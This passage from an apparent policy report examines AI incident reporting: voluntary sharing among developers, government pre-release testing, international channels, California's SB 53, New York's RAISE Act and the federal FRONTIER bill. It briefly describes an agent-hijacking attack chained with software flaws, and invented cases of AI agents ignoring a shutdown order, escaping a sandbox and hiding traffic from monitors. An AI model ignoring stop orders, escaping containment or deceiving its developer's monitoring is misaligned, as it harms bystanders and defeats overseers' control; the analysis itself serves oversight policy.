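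For lawyers, the most important question about ANCHOR-CI, CIPAC's successor, is whether its meetings have CIPAC's exemption from the open-meeting rules. AI developers would also need a place in it. CIPAC organized companies by sector, and AI was not a separate sector, so developers had to fit under another one, most naturally information technology.

### Secrets, privilege and lawsuits

A trade secret loses its legal protection if the owner does not take reasonable steps to keep it secret, so sending a training method to a rival without a confidentiality agreement could destroy its value. Under the 2015 Act, sharing information with the federal government does not waive trade secret protection or privilege, but competitors sharing with each other must rely on a contract for that protection. The Frontier Model Forum says it has built legal arrangements to protect intellectual property, but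 because its agreement is private, outsiders cannot tell how a member would enforce them.

Sharing an incident report can put legal privilege at risk. After an AI agent escapes from a test, a company's lawyers may ask consultants to find out why. If the company then sends the consultants' report to its rivals, a plaintiff can argue that the report is no longer confidential legal work. After Capital One's 2019 data breach, a federal court ordered the bank to hand over a consultant's report, partly because the bank would have needed one for business reasons anyway. The bank had also given copies to regulators and an accountant. AI companies can lower the risk by writing a separate technical account for the channel and keeping legal advice out of it.

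Neither the contract nor the 2015 Act protects the company from liability for the incident itself. If a developer's agent copies a hospital's patient records, the patients can sue over the theft even though they cannot sue over the warning the developer sent to its competitors. Their lawyers can also ask a court to order the disclosure of that warning. If the developer described the agent's behavior in a message in May and the theft happened in July, the message would be damaging because it would show that the developer already knew about the behavior, and the rivals who received it would have copies. The developer's lawyers will be tempted to delete dates and causes from such messages, but other companies often need those details to check whether their own agents could do the same.

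### Should sharing trigger a duty to report?

A regulator could also use the same message as evidence against the sender, which is why the Forum does not want sharing by itself to create a duty to report. Many reporting deadlines run from when a company discovers an incident or has good reason to believe that one has happened. A tester who sees an agent contact a stranger's server may not know for days whether the agent did any harm. If she warns other companies that afternoon, a regulator could later treat her message as proof that her company discovered an incident that day. Her lawyer would therefore advise her to wait until the facts were clear, and the warning would reach other developers days later.

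The Forum has not published evidence of how often this happens, but the reasoning is plausible, especially for near misses. However, a loosely worded exemption could be abused. If a law excused companies from reporting information they had shared through a recognized channel, a developer could send five rivals a short account of a serious break-in and tell the authorities nothing. The companies with the most to hide would have the most reason to use the channel. The late disclosures of 2026 make this a realistic worry.

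A law can avoid that result by making the duty to report depend only on the event. If the break-in meets the legal definition, the company must report it on time, whether or not it has told anyone else. If it does not, warning a competitor does not create a duty to report. The FAA takes a similar approach with pilots, since it can still investigate a violation that it learns about elsewhere after a pilot reports it to NASA.

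Lawmakers would have to decide whether a regulator may read the messages that companies share through the channel. Barring the regulator from reading them would encourage candor, and investigators could get most of the facts from the company's own logs. But the logs may not show when managers understood what had happened, and a company that told its rivals in May and the authorities in August could use the ban to conceal the delay. One compromise would let the regulator see when a company sent a warning and which incident it concerned, but not the technical contents. Companies would be a little more careful about what they sent, and the regulator could catch those that warned competitors long before reporting to the authorities.

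## What do companies and governments tell one another without being required to?

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK's AI Security Institute test models that companies choose to give them before public release, though neither can demand a model. This access reveals more than a message about a model would. Exchange between governments is newer, and much of it consists of declarations and plans from the autumn of 2026, after AI agents had broken into several organizations' computers.

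### What the testers receive

CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, signed its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. The agreements gave the institute access to major new models before and after release, and it planned to suggest safety improvements to both companies. CAISI has since renegotiated both agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. In May 2026, CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (now SpaceXAI). The announcement of these agreements did not name Amazon or Meta, the other two members of the Frontier Model Forum.

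CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers frequently supply models with reduced or removed safeguards. Testers can use a model that answers everything to find out what it knows about making a nerve agent, for example, and so how much a criminal would gain from a jailbreak. Asking an ordinary chatbot the same questions mostly shows whether it refuses. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

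The British institute opened in November 2023 and took its present name in February 2025. It also gets more access than an ordinary customer. When it tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in 2025, OpenAI gave it unpublished details of those safeguards, a version of the model that does not refuse requests, and the reasoning of the monitor that decides what to block. The institute sends its findings to the developer and publishes a selection. Its first published results, in May 2024, identified five models only by color, so readers could not tell which product each result described, but later reports named the model.

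### A flaw that a tester found

In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, which operates a web browser and other programs on a user's behalf. CAISI's staff tried to break in and found two new security flaws. At first the flaws seemed useless to an attacker because of OpenAI's other defenses. The testers then combined them with agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, and the combined attack worked about half the time. A skilled attacker could have controlled the computer the agent was using in that session and posed as the user on websites where the user had logged in.

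CAISI privately told OpenAI about the flaws, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. The public learned of them in September, when both organizations described the work. Both had reason to advertise their cooperation, but they gave enough detail to show that OpenAI changed a product in response to a private warning.

It was also a fairly easy case, because the repair involved ordinary software security and the warning had only one recipient. CAISI could in principle look for the same weakness in the agents of all five companies it has agreements with. Those agreements determine whether it may tell one company what it found at another, but CAISI has not published them.

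### Where a finding goes next

US government agencies share findings through a taskforce called Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS). It began in November 2024 with members from the Defense Department, the National Security Agency, the Energy Department and ten of its laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026 it included more than ten agencies, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. The members jointly develop tests, assess risks and try to break models' safeguards. Their evaluators can also take part in CAISI's tests, and they send comments through the taskforce.

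Suppose a model without safeguards gives a detailed answer about the design of a nuclear weapon. CAISI's computer scientists cannot tell whether the answer is right, but a physicist at an Energy Department laboratory can, and she tells CAISI that it is accurate. Colleagues from other agencies check the model for similar knowledge of biology or cyberattacks. The developer may hear only that the answer is dangerous, because explaining which part was correct would confirm a secret.

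In 2025 the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after American nuclear weapons, wrote a list of signs that separate dangerous nuclear questions from harmless ones, and kept its level of secrecy low enough for Anthropic's engineers to read it. Anthropic used the list to build a filter, which caught about 95 percent of the dangerous questions in a set of invented conversations and stopped none of the harmless ones. Its accuracy may differ with real users, who write less predictably.

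NIST's announcement of the 2026 agreements mentions no limits on what other agencies may do with a finding. Federal law makes it a crime for officials to disclose a company's trade secrets without authorization, but it does little to stop agencies from sharing them with each other. The 2015 Act's limits on how agencies use threat indicators would probably not cover a test result about biology. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which imposed the Fable 5 ban. A developer could try to negotiate a promise that test results will not lead to a ban, but officials would struggle to defend it if a test showed that a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

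In April 2024, the US and British governments also agreed to share information with each other about the capabilities and risks of AI models. Their testing institutes then jointly tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. Joint testing avoids much of the difficulty of sharing secrets, because the company gives both governments access and neither has to pass on what the company told it privately.

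### The September declaration and the Singapore pilot

On 21 September 2026, the leaders of 20 countries and the European Commission issued a declaration on frontier AI. In the text, found in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), they ask governments to strengthen transparency, "including shared reporting of serious safety incidents". They also ask UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards and verify compliance. The declaration is not binding. According to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), it creates no agency and sets no technical thresholds, and the United States, China, Britain and France were not among the first signatories. France endorsed it later.

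The declaration does not define a serious incident or name anyone to receive reports. On 28 October, at an online meeting that Norway and Finland hosted for 22 countries and the European Commission, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed starting with a trial. According to The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety*, a small group of countries and other interested parties would first agree on categories of incident and what information to share, then explore how to collect and exchange it securely. They would consider a wider framework only after the trial.

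Wong, citing aviation as his model, wanted reports from AI users as well as developers. He observed that information about the safety of frontier models now comes from developers, although governments and businesses also run into failures and near misses. For example, a hospital's AI assistant might misread an instruction and cancel a hundred appointments. Staff restore them within the hour, nobody is hurt, and no law requires a report. Under the pilot, the hospital could tell its own government, which could warn hospitals abroad that use the same assistant.

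The hospital would know what the assistant did but seldom why, so the pilot would need developers to explain the causes. Wong invited "interested parties", which could include them. By early December there was no public sign that the pilot had started or that any country had formally joined.

### A common form and the Paris Declaration

Wong's first step, agreeing on what a report should contain, can build on existing work. In February 2025 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy democracies, published a common reporting framework for AI incidents. It lists 29 pieces of information that a report might include, such as what happened, when, what harm followed and which system was involved. Seven are mandatory for anyone who adopts the framework, but no country has to adopt it.

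The OECD had already defined an AI incident as an event in which an AI system leads to harm, and an AI hazard as one that could plausibly lead to an incident. On those definitions, a near miss is a hazard. The OECD has not set up a confidential channel to go with its form. Its public incident monitor relies on news stories, so it misses whatever companies and governments keep to themselves. In 2025 the European Commission referred to the framework in draft guidance on the reports that EU law requires. But countries that use the same form can still disagree about how bad an event must be before they report it.

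Nine governments and nine companies took up the classification of AI incidents in Paris on 9 November. The governments included Britain, Canada, France and Japan, and the companies included Anthropic, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Google, Meta, Singapore, the United States and China did not sign. In the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), the signatories said they were committed to information sharing, reporting and early warning, but the details are weaker. They "recognize the value" of classifying incidents in the same way and of sharing timely information about serious ones, including early signs of harm. They also agreed on the value of exploring whether a new mechanism would help.

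In the declaration's clearest promise about confidentiality, the governments committed to offer employees and others secure, confidential channels for raising concerns about systemic risks without legal or professional retaliation. An engineer could use such a channel to report a near miss that her employer had kept quiet. The declaration sets no date for opening these channels, and a promise by the Dutch government would do little for an engineer in California unless that government could protect her from an American employer.

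### A hotline between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China agreed on 25 September to establish a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents and a separate dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). The channel would help the two governments calm a crisis. They gave no starting date. According to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would tell the other.

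Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test at an American company and breaks into the network of a Chinese power station. The engineers there see an intrusion from American addresses, which could be the beginning of a military attack. Washington could send Beijing the addresses and times, explain that the agent had escaped from a test, and confirm that the company had stopped it. Beijing could check the addresses and times against its own records, but it would still have to decide whether to believe that the break-in was an accident, because a spy agency could offer the same excuse.

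Washington cannot alert Beijing to an AI incident if the company involved has not reported it. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said that each country would first need domestic rules requiring its big AI developers to disclose serious incidents. The two governments would also have to agree on how serious an incident must be to warrant an alert, and would probably need technical staff. The US task force did not put an official in charge of designing a process for alerts from laboratories until October. Since November 2025, China has required network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents, some within an hour. A break-in by an AI agent could count as one.

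The experts VOA interviewed had different thresholds in mind for using the channel. Triolo thought an agent's unauthorized access to websites in either country would likely trigger a message. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's threshold would produce more messages and catch problems earlier. Chan's would reserve the channel for emergencies, but an intrusion that looks like spying can start a crisis before anyone is hurt.

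On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent still described the channel as something the two sides had agreed to establish, and he expected them to exchange practices for testing models before release, The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Afterward, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He announced no progress on the incident channel. The Chinese account promised greater cooperation on AI, The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported. By early December, however, neither government had said the channel was working. Their next meeting was due in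 mid-December in Miami.

### Why a government hesitates to pass on a report

Even friendly governments have trouble sharing what they learn in confidence. Suppose British testers find that an American company's model can help an amateur grow a dangerous virus, and want to warn another country's health ministry. The company may have handed over the model on condition that the results stay private. The testers would then need the company's permission, or would have to remove anything that revealed how the model or its safeguards work.

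The ministry would then have to protect the warning from journalists' requests, court orders, careless staff and foreign spies. Under British law, confidential information from another state is exempt from public records requests, and American agencies can classify such information. Each additional country has its own rules, and a cautious sender will share only what it would trust the least secure member of the group to protect. Classification can also keep a warning from the hospital or laboratory that needs it, which may employ nobody with permission to read it. Intelligence services usually require recipients to ask before passing anything on, so a warning can stop at the first ministry it reaches.

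A report can also reveal what the sending government can do. If British testers describe how they got the model to help, they may disclose a method that other testers or spies had not discovered. A government that reports an agent's break-in shows which networks it watches and how long it took to notice. If the agent broke into one of the government's own ministries, the report also reveals a weakness there.

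Intelligence agencies often write two versions of a report, a full one for a few readers and a shorter one that leaves out sources and methods. An AI warning could work the same way. The short version might say only that test agents have been using passwords left in old log files, and that anyone who runs such tests should delete them. Recipients could act on it without knowing the company, the model or the victim. People trying to find out why the agent went looking for passwords most need the full version, but the explanation may lie in training methods that the developer regards as trade secrets.

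Triolo told VOA that whether the US-China channel lasts would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information. A hotline needs much less sensitive information than a scheme for learning from mistakes. To prevent a misunderstanding, Washington can send Beijing a few addresses and times without describing the model. Members of Wong's pilot would want to know what caused each failure, which is what companies and governments most want to keep secret. Although it links rivals, the US-China channel could therefore be easier to run than a pilot among friends, provided that Washington and Beijing can agree on when to use it.

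## What must frontier developers report to California and other US states?

CAISI's tests and Singapore's pilot are voluntary for companies, but California has made some information sharing compulsory. Since 1 January 2026, its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required developers of the largest models to report certain incidents to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). The public cannot obtain these reports.

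Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill. In its analysis for lawmakers, *SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called the new bill "very light-touch" and listed the concessions its supporters had made to win over opponents. They had dropped independent audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and limited the heaviest duties to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, up from $100 million.

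### Who has to report

The text of SB 53 in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 calculations. Ten thousand chips that each perform a quadrillion calculations per second would take almost four months to do that many. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count toward the total, so a developer can cross the threshold by continuing to train an older model.

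A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a model that it intends to take past the threshold. If it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, it is a large frontier developer and has more duties.

| Under SB 53 | Smaller frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Must report critical safety incidents | Yes | Yes |
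| Must send summaries of risks from internal use of its models | No | Yes |
| Must give staff an anonymous internal channel for concerns | No | Yes |
| Faces the act's penalty for failing to report | No | Yes |

The last row looks like an oversight. A start-up with $100 million in revenue that trains a very large model must report incidents, but the penalty clause mentions only large developers.

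Cal OES has no official list of companies that owe it reports, because developers do not have to register. It can find the large ones through the safety frameworks they must publish. Smaller ones must publish a short report when they release a model, but one that uses its model only internally may have published nothing. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, by the legal research group LawAI, identified only two publicly known frontier developers in January 2026, OpenAI and xAI, and only OpenAI as a large one. That count depended on what was known about each company's computing power, so it was probably too low even then.

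### The four kinds of incident

Developers must report a "critical safety incident", which can take four forms.

| What happens | What harm the definition requires |
|---|---|
| Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them | Death or bodily injury |
| A "catastrophic risk" becomes real | Harm that results from it |
| The developer loses control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury |
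| A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behavior | None, but the deception must show a materially increased catastrophic risk |

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

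- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

Under these conditions, a developer does not have to tell Cal OES that thieves copied a model's weights if nobody is hurt, even though the thieves could quickly remove the model's safeguards. The second item on the list also excludes cyberattacks in which a person directs the model, because the model is not acting without oversight.

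It is unclear how much harm the second kind of incident requires. Suppose a model helps someone make a nerve agent that could have killed hundreds of people, and the attack injures 12. One reading is that the catastrophic risk never became real, because it was a risk of more than 50 victims and the attack had only 12. Another is that the risk did become real, and the 12 injuries are the resulting harm. The first reading is defensible, but a prudent developer would report the attack, since a prosecutor or judge might prefer the second.

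SB 53 also excludes the risk from information that the public could get in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model, such as a textbook. This would have been relevant to the argument over Fable 5, in which Anthropic maintained that other models gave the same help, because a developer cannot claim the exclusion by showing that a competitor's chatbot provides the information.

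Late in the process, lawmakers limited some categories to events that cause actual harm. They left a wider definition in the part of the act that protects employees, under which unauthorized access to the weights also counts if it causes property damage or loss. The staff who handle these risks are therefore responsible for some events that their employer need not report.

### Two invented cases

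Suppose a large developer lets its own frontier model run the cooling equipment in a laboratory. On 4 March a supervisor orders the model to stop, but it continues and opens a valve, and the hot water burns a technician. The company must report the event to Cal OES by 19 March because it lost control of a frontier model and someone was hurt. One injured person is enough to require a report of this kind of incident.

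The supervisor's order matters because the act does not define "loss of control". If nobody had told the model to stop and it had misread a gauge, the company could call the event a malfunction and argue that it never lost control. It might then not have to report the event, even though the technician's burn would be the same.

In the second case, a developer tests how well an agent can attack computers. The agent gets out of its sandbox, breaks into a payroll company's servers and copies the records of 40,000 workers. The payroll company spends $3 million on repairs, and nobody is physically hurt.

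The agent did not touch any model's weights, so this is not the first kind of incident. An unsupervised cyberattack is on the list of catastrophic conduct, but the $3 million involved is far below the $1 billion threshold. The developer has lost control of the agent, but the third category does not apply because no one died or was injured. The deception category does not apply either, because the agent attacked an outsider and did not try to mislead its developer. The developer therefore does not have to report the incident to Cal OES, although it may have to answer to the payroll company, and data breach laws may require someone to tell the workers. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 raised the same problem with the definition.

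The answer could change if the agent had also disguised its traffic so that the developer's monitoring software would miss it. The test was designed to provoke hacking, not deception of the developer, so the exception for tests probably would not apply. The company would then have to make the first judgment about whether its own model's deception showed a materially increased catastrophic risk, and reasonable engineers could disagree about that.

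### What a report contains, and when it is due

Cal OES's form must collect the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. A company could comply in a paragraph and does not have to give the cause, the repair or the model's logs. If it learns more later, it may file an amended report but does not have to.

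A short first notice lets developers report an incident without guessing at its cause, but Cal OES may never learn the cause if no follow-up is required. In the cooling case, the first report would probably record that the model ignored an order. Anyone trying to prevent a repeat would find it more useful to know whether the same training method could make the company's next model ignore orders too.

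The normal deadline is 15 days after the developer discovers the incident. If it discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must tell an appropriate authority, which need not be Cal OES, within 24 hours. If the model in the laboratory still controlled the valves and other people were in the building, the fire department would be more useful than Cal OES. The safest course would be to call the fire department within 24 hours and also send Cal OES the ordinary report.

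The 24-hour rule applies only once there has been a critical safety incident. If a developer finds that its model can give an amateur working instructions for a pathogen, but nobody has used them, the finding does not count as an incident. SB 53 does not require the developer to warn Cal OES, as LawAI points out. CAISI's voluntary tests are more likely to bring such a finding to the government.

### Confidential summaries of internal use

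Developers often use a model internally for weeks or months before releasing it, or never release it. SB 53 requires public reports only when a model is released, so those reports would not cover a dangerous model used only internally. An earlier version of the bill would have made developers publish their assessments of internal risk. Lawmakers instead required large developers to send Cal OES a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

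The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses and gives Cal OES in writing. For example, a company that uses its newest model to write most of its software might assess whether the model could insert hidden flaws or copy itself to outside servers. The summary could tell Cal OES that the assessors judged both unlikely, and why. The act does not specify a summary's length or contents, so companies might send anything from two pages to 20.

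Cal OES must restrict the summaries to staff with a specific need to know. The act lists outside bodies that may receive incident reports but none that may receive the summaries. The summaries are probably the most closely held documents in California's system and the most likely to contain an early warning, because an assessment can be done before anyone is hurt.

### After a report arrives

Developers and members of the public submit reports through the same secure online portal, which is on Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page, among the state cybersecurity center's pages. Cal OES must review every report from a developer but can choose whether to review those from the public.

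Incident reports, internal-use summaries and reports from certain employees are exempt from the California Public Records Act, so a journalist cannot use the act to get them from Cal OES. Lawmakers justified this by finding that publication could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. The exemption does not stop a developer from publishing its own report.

Cal OES or the state's attorney general may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies. Either must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. CalMatters (2025) reported that lawmakers and the governor would see the reports, possibly with parts removed. The law permits this but does not require it, so a report could stay with Cal OES.

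Once a copy of a report reaches a federal agency, federal records law would apply instead of the state's exemption, and the developer would have to rely on the federal exemption for confidential commercial information. SB 53 also does not limit what a federal agency may do with a report. If Cal OES forwarded one to the Commerce Department, officials there could use it as grounds for a ban like the one on Fable 5.

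The list of recipients includes no companies. Suppose the model in the laboratory ignored the order because of a flaw in a tool that other developers also use. Cal OES would know about the flaw, but the act gives it no procedure for warning those developers. It could perhaps publish a general warning without naming the company or the model, since a records exemption lets an agency refuse requests for records but does not necessarily forbid it to publish advice. Otherwise, the developer would have to warn them through the Frontier Model Forum or another voluntary channel.

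From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must give the legislature and governor a yearly report with "anonymized and aggregated" information about the incidents it has reviewed. The report must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

Anonymity will be hard with so few companies. If the report mentions an injury caused by a model that controlled laboratory equipment, many people in the industry will know whose model it was. If Cal OES removes more detail to prevent this, the report may contain little besides an incident count, and a low count could mean that models were safe, that the definition was narrow, or that companies did not report. Cal OES could make the count easier to interpret by also publishing how many reports it judged not to qualify and how many of the tips it reviewed came from the public.

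#### Sorting the reports

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, describes how California sorts incident information as one of the state's most important early choices, because it will shape how the state manages these risks for years. The report also concludes that California will need to ensure it receives enough information on serious incidents. It presents SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later laws, so a poor system for reading reports would waste much of the law's value. Michael Chen, a co-author, has since taken a job at Cal OES, so the report may reach its intended readers quickly.

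It would be better to sort the reports first by whether the danger is continuing and whether other companies' models could pose the same danger. Sorting by the number of people hurt would be easier but would put the reports in the wrong order. The burn in the laboratory might come from a faulty sensor, while a deception report with no victims might describe a model that had learned to hide its actions from every monitor the company had. Cal OES would need specialists to judge whether other models could pose the same danger, and a four-item form gives them little to work with. They could ask the developer for more, but SB 53 gives Cal OES no express power to demand records or inspect a company.

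LawAI identifies a similar weakness after a report is filed. Cal OES has no clear power to make a company change its behavior, and the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene unless someone has broken the law. A developer can therefore meet its duty to report by disclosing an alarming incident on time, even if it does nothing about the cause.

### Penalties, tips and whistleblowers

A large developer can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if it fails to report an incident, breaks its published safety framework, or makes certain false statements about catastrophic risk. Only the attorney general can sue. For a company that just qualifies as large, $1 million is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. A developer about to release an important model might lose more than that from a week's delay, so embarrassment and the fear of stricter laws probably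 do more than the penalty to make companies comply.

The attorney general also has to find out about the violation. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants stronger rules, argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and will depend on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's own suspicions. That is a fair reading, since the audit requirement was removed before the law passed. Reports from employees and outsiders are therefore particularly important.

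Anyone can use the Cal OES portal. A nurse whose hospital uses an AI assistant could report that the assistant kept changing a patient's dose after staff tried to shut it off. She would have to explain why the event qualified as a critical safety incident, and she might not know whether the assistant ran on a frontier model. Her report would still alert Cal OES, which could then ask the developer about the event.

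Employees know more but also take a greater risk when they report. How well SB 53 and older California law protect them depends on their job and what they report. The following examples are invented.

| Who reports, and what | Protection from retaliation |
|---|---|
| An accountant tells the attorney general that her company hid a critical safety incident | Yes. Any employee may report a suspected violation of the law to a government agency |
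| A member of the safety team warns a federal agency that a model poses a catastrophic risk, though the company has broken no law | Yes, if she has reasonable cause to believe that the danger is specific and substantial |
| A marketing employee gives the same warning | Probably not, because her job does not involve these risks |
| A contractor whom the company hired to test the model gives the same warning | Probably not, because the law protects employees only |

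SB 53's protection for warnings about catastrophic risk covers staff "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". LawAI expects this to include most people whose work concerns AI safety, though a court might read it more narrowly. It excludes contractors, whom lawmakers removed from the bill during the final negotiations. This is a serious gap because AI companies often hire outsiders to attack their models before release, and these people may be the first to see a danger.

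A member of the safety team also has to judge whether the danger could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cost more than $1 billion. Few people could estimate that with any confidence, and LawAI worries that the uncertainty will discourage employees from speaking up. By comparison, New York's general whistleblower law can protect someone who warns of serious harm to one person.

Large developers must also run an internal process through which these staff can raise concerns anonymously. The company must update the person who raised the concern every month and brief its officers and directors at least every quarter, except any accused in the complaint. An employee may use the process if she acts in good faith, but she is protected from retaliation only if she has reasonable cause. An employee who is sincere but has weak evidence may therefore be unable to sue over retaliation under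 this part of the law if the company identifies her.

The state labor commissioner can fine an employer up to $10,000 for retaliation, which is too little to deter a large developer. A lawsuit by the employee is a stronger deterrent. Once she shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. A court can also order the company to stop retaliating while the case continues, and can make it pay her legal fees.

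### New York, Illinois and a failed bill in Utah

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois has passed SB 315. Ziosi et al., writing for Carnegie, describe both as similar frameworks inspired by California's SB 53. A company with users in all three states must therefore follow several sets of rules for the same incident, and the shortest deadline will in practice govern all of its reports.

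New York's deadline is much shorter than California's. Developers will have 72 hours after determining that an incident has occurred to notify a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. In the cooling case, a company that recognized the incident on 4 March would have to notify New York by 7 March if its law applied. The company could wait until 19 March to notify California, but would have little reason to do so once New York's officials knew.

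California's deadline runs from when the developer discovers the incident, and New York's from when the developer determines that one occurred. A company that investigates for three weeks before deciding that an event qualifies might therefore meet New York's shorter deadline and miss California's longer one.

Utah's HB 286, sponsored by Republican Doug Fiefia, would have also required reports to the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy within 15 days. It passed a House committee without a dissenting vote, but the White House told the state Senate's majority leader in February 2026 that the bill was "unfixable", and it died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

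### The federal FRONTIER bill

Congress has considered replacing these state rules with a national one. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026, days after the news of the Hugging Face break-in. The bill uses the same threshold as California, 10^26 calculations, and every developer above it would have to report incidents and publish information about its models. Larger developers would also have to publish safety frameworks, register with the government and pay for annual independent audits. Licensed outside organizations would continually assess the very largest developers.

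The table compares the bill, as introduced, with the laws in California and New York.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | FRONTIER bill as introduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a report | A critical safety incident; three of the four kinds require harm | A safety incident, under a framework similar to California's | A critical safety incident; only one of the four kinds requires harm |
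| Deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Recipient | Cal OES | An office in the Department of Financial Services | A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
| Confidentiality and publication | Exempt from records requests; anonymized yearly report | Yearly report by the office | Reports arrive through a confidential mechanism |

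Under the bill, developers would have to report three kinds of incident even if they caused no harm: unauthorized access to a model's weights, loss of control, and deception to get around the developer's controls. A developer would therefore have to report the theft of weights at once, and very probably the payroll break-in too. The bill might also cover an agent that leaves its sandbox without doing damage. Officials would see the early signs that California's law misses, but they would also have to sort many more reports, and the bill provided no money for the new office.

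According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), the new under secretary would receive the reports, write the detailed rules and license the outside assessors. Another part of the bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The same department could therefore receive a company's account of an incident and suspend its model. Aviation separated incident reporting from enforcement so that pilots would speak freely. The comparison is imperfect because FRONTIER's reports would be compulsory, but a company that fears a suspension can still write a less informative report.

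ARI's *Reps. Trahan and Obernolte Introduce Revised AI Regulatory Measure* criticizes the bill for giving whistleblowers no avenue to report violations. An engineer could submit an incident report through the confidential mechanism, which would be open to the public, but the bill would not protect her job.

#### Which state rules would it displace?

Section 9(b) of the bill would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that Trahan's office expected it to replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules. States could still enforce their general laws, set rules for businesses that use AI, protect children and decide what AI their own agencies buy, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy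 Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

On 19 November, Trahan released a summary of a different approach that she called "floor preemption". State laws that protect people more than the federal law would survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). If the federal reporting rules stayed as strict as they were in July, California's would probably give way, because its deadline is longer and it covers fewer events. New York's would be harder to classify because its deadline is the same length, so the outcome would depend on which incidents each law covers. The summary was not the full text, and someone would have to decide which law is more protective when one covers more incidents and another has a shorter deadline.

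SB 53 lets Cal OES designate a federal rule that is at least substantially equivalent to California's, and developers can then choose to follow the federal rule instead. Failing to follow it would still violate California law. But the federal rule need not require developers to send reports to the state, so Cal OES could end up enforcing a duty to report without seeing the reports.

The FRONTIER bill had not become law by 1 December. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cited a Politico report that Trahan might go ahead without her fellow sponsor, Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes. Her version would protect stricter state laws, widen incident reporting, and make developers disclose more about AI systems that help build their successors. In September, Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing in November and perhaps a full House vote in December.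 Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then has to start again.

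## What must be reported to the EU, and who may see it?

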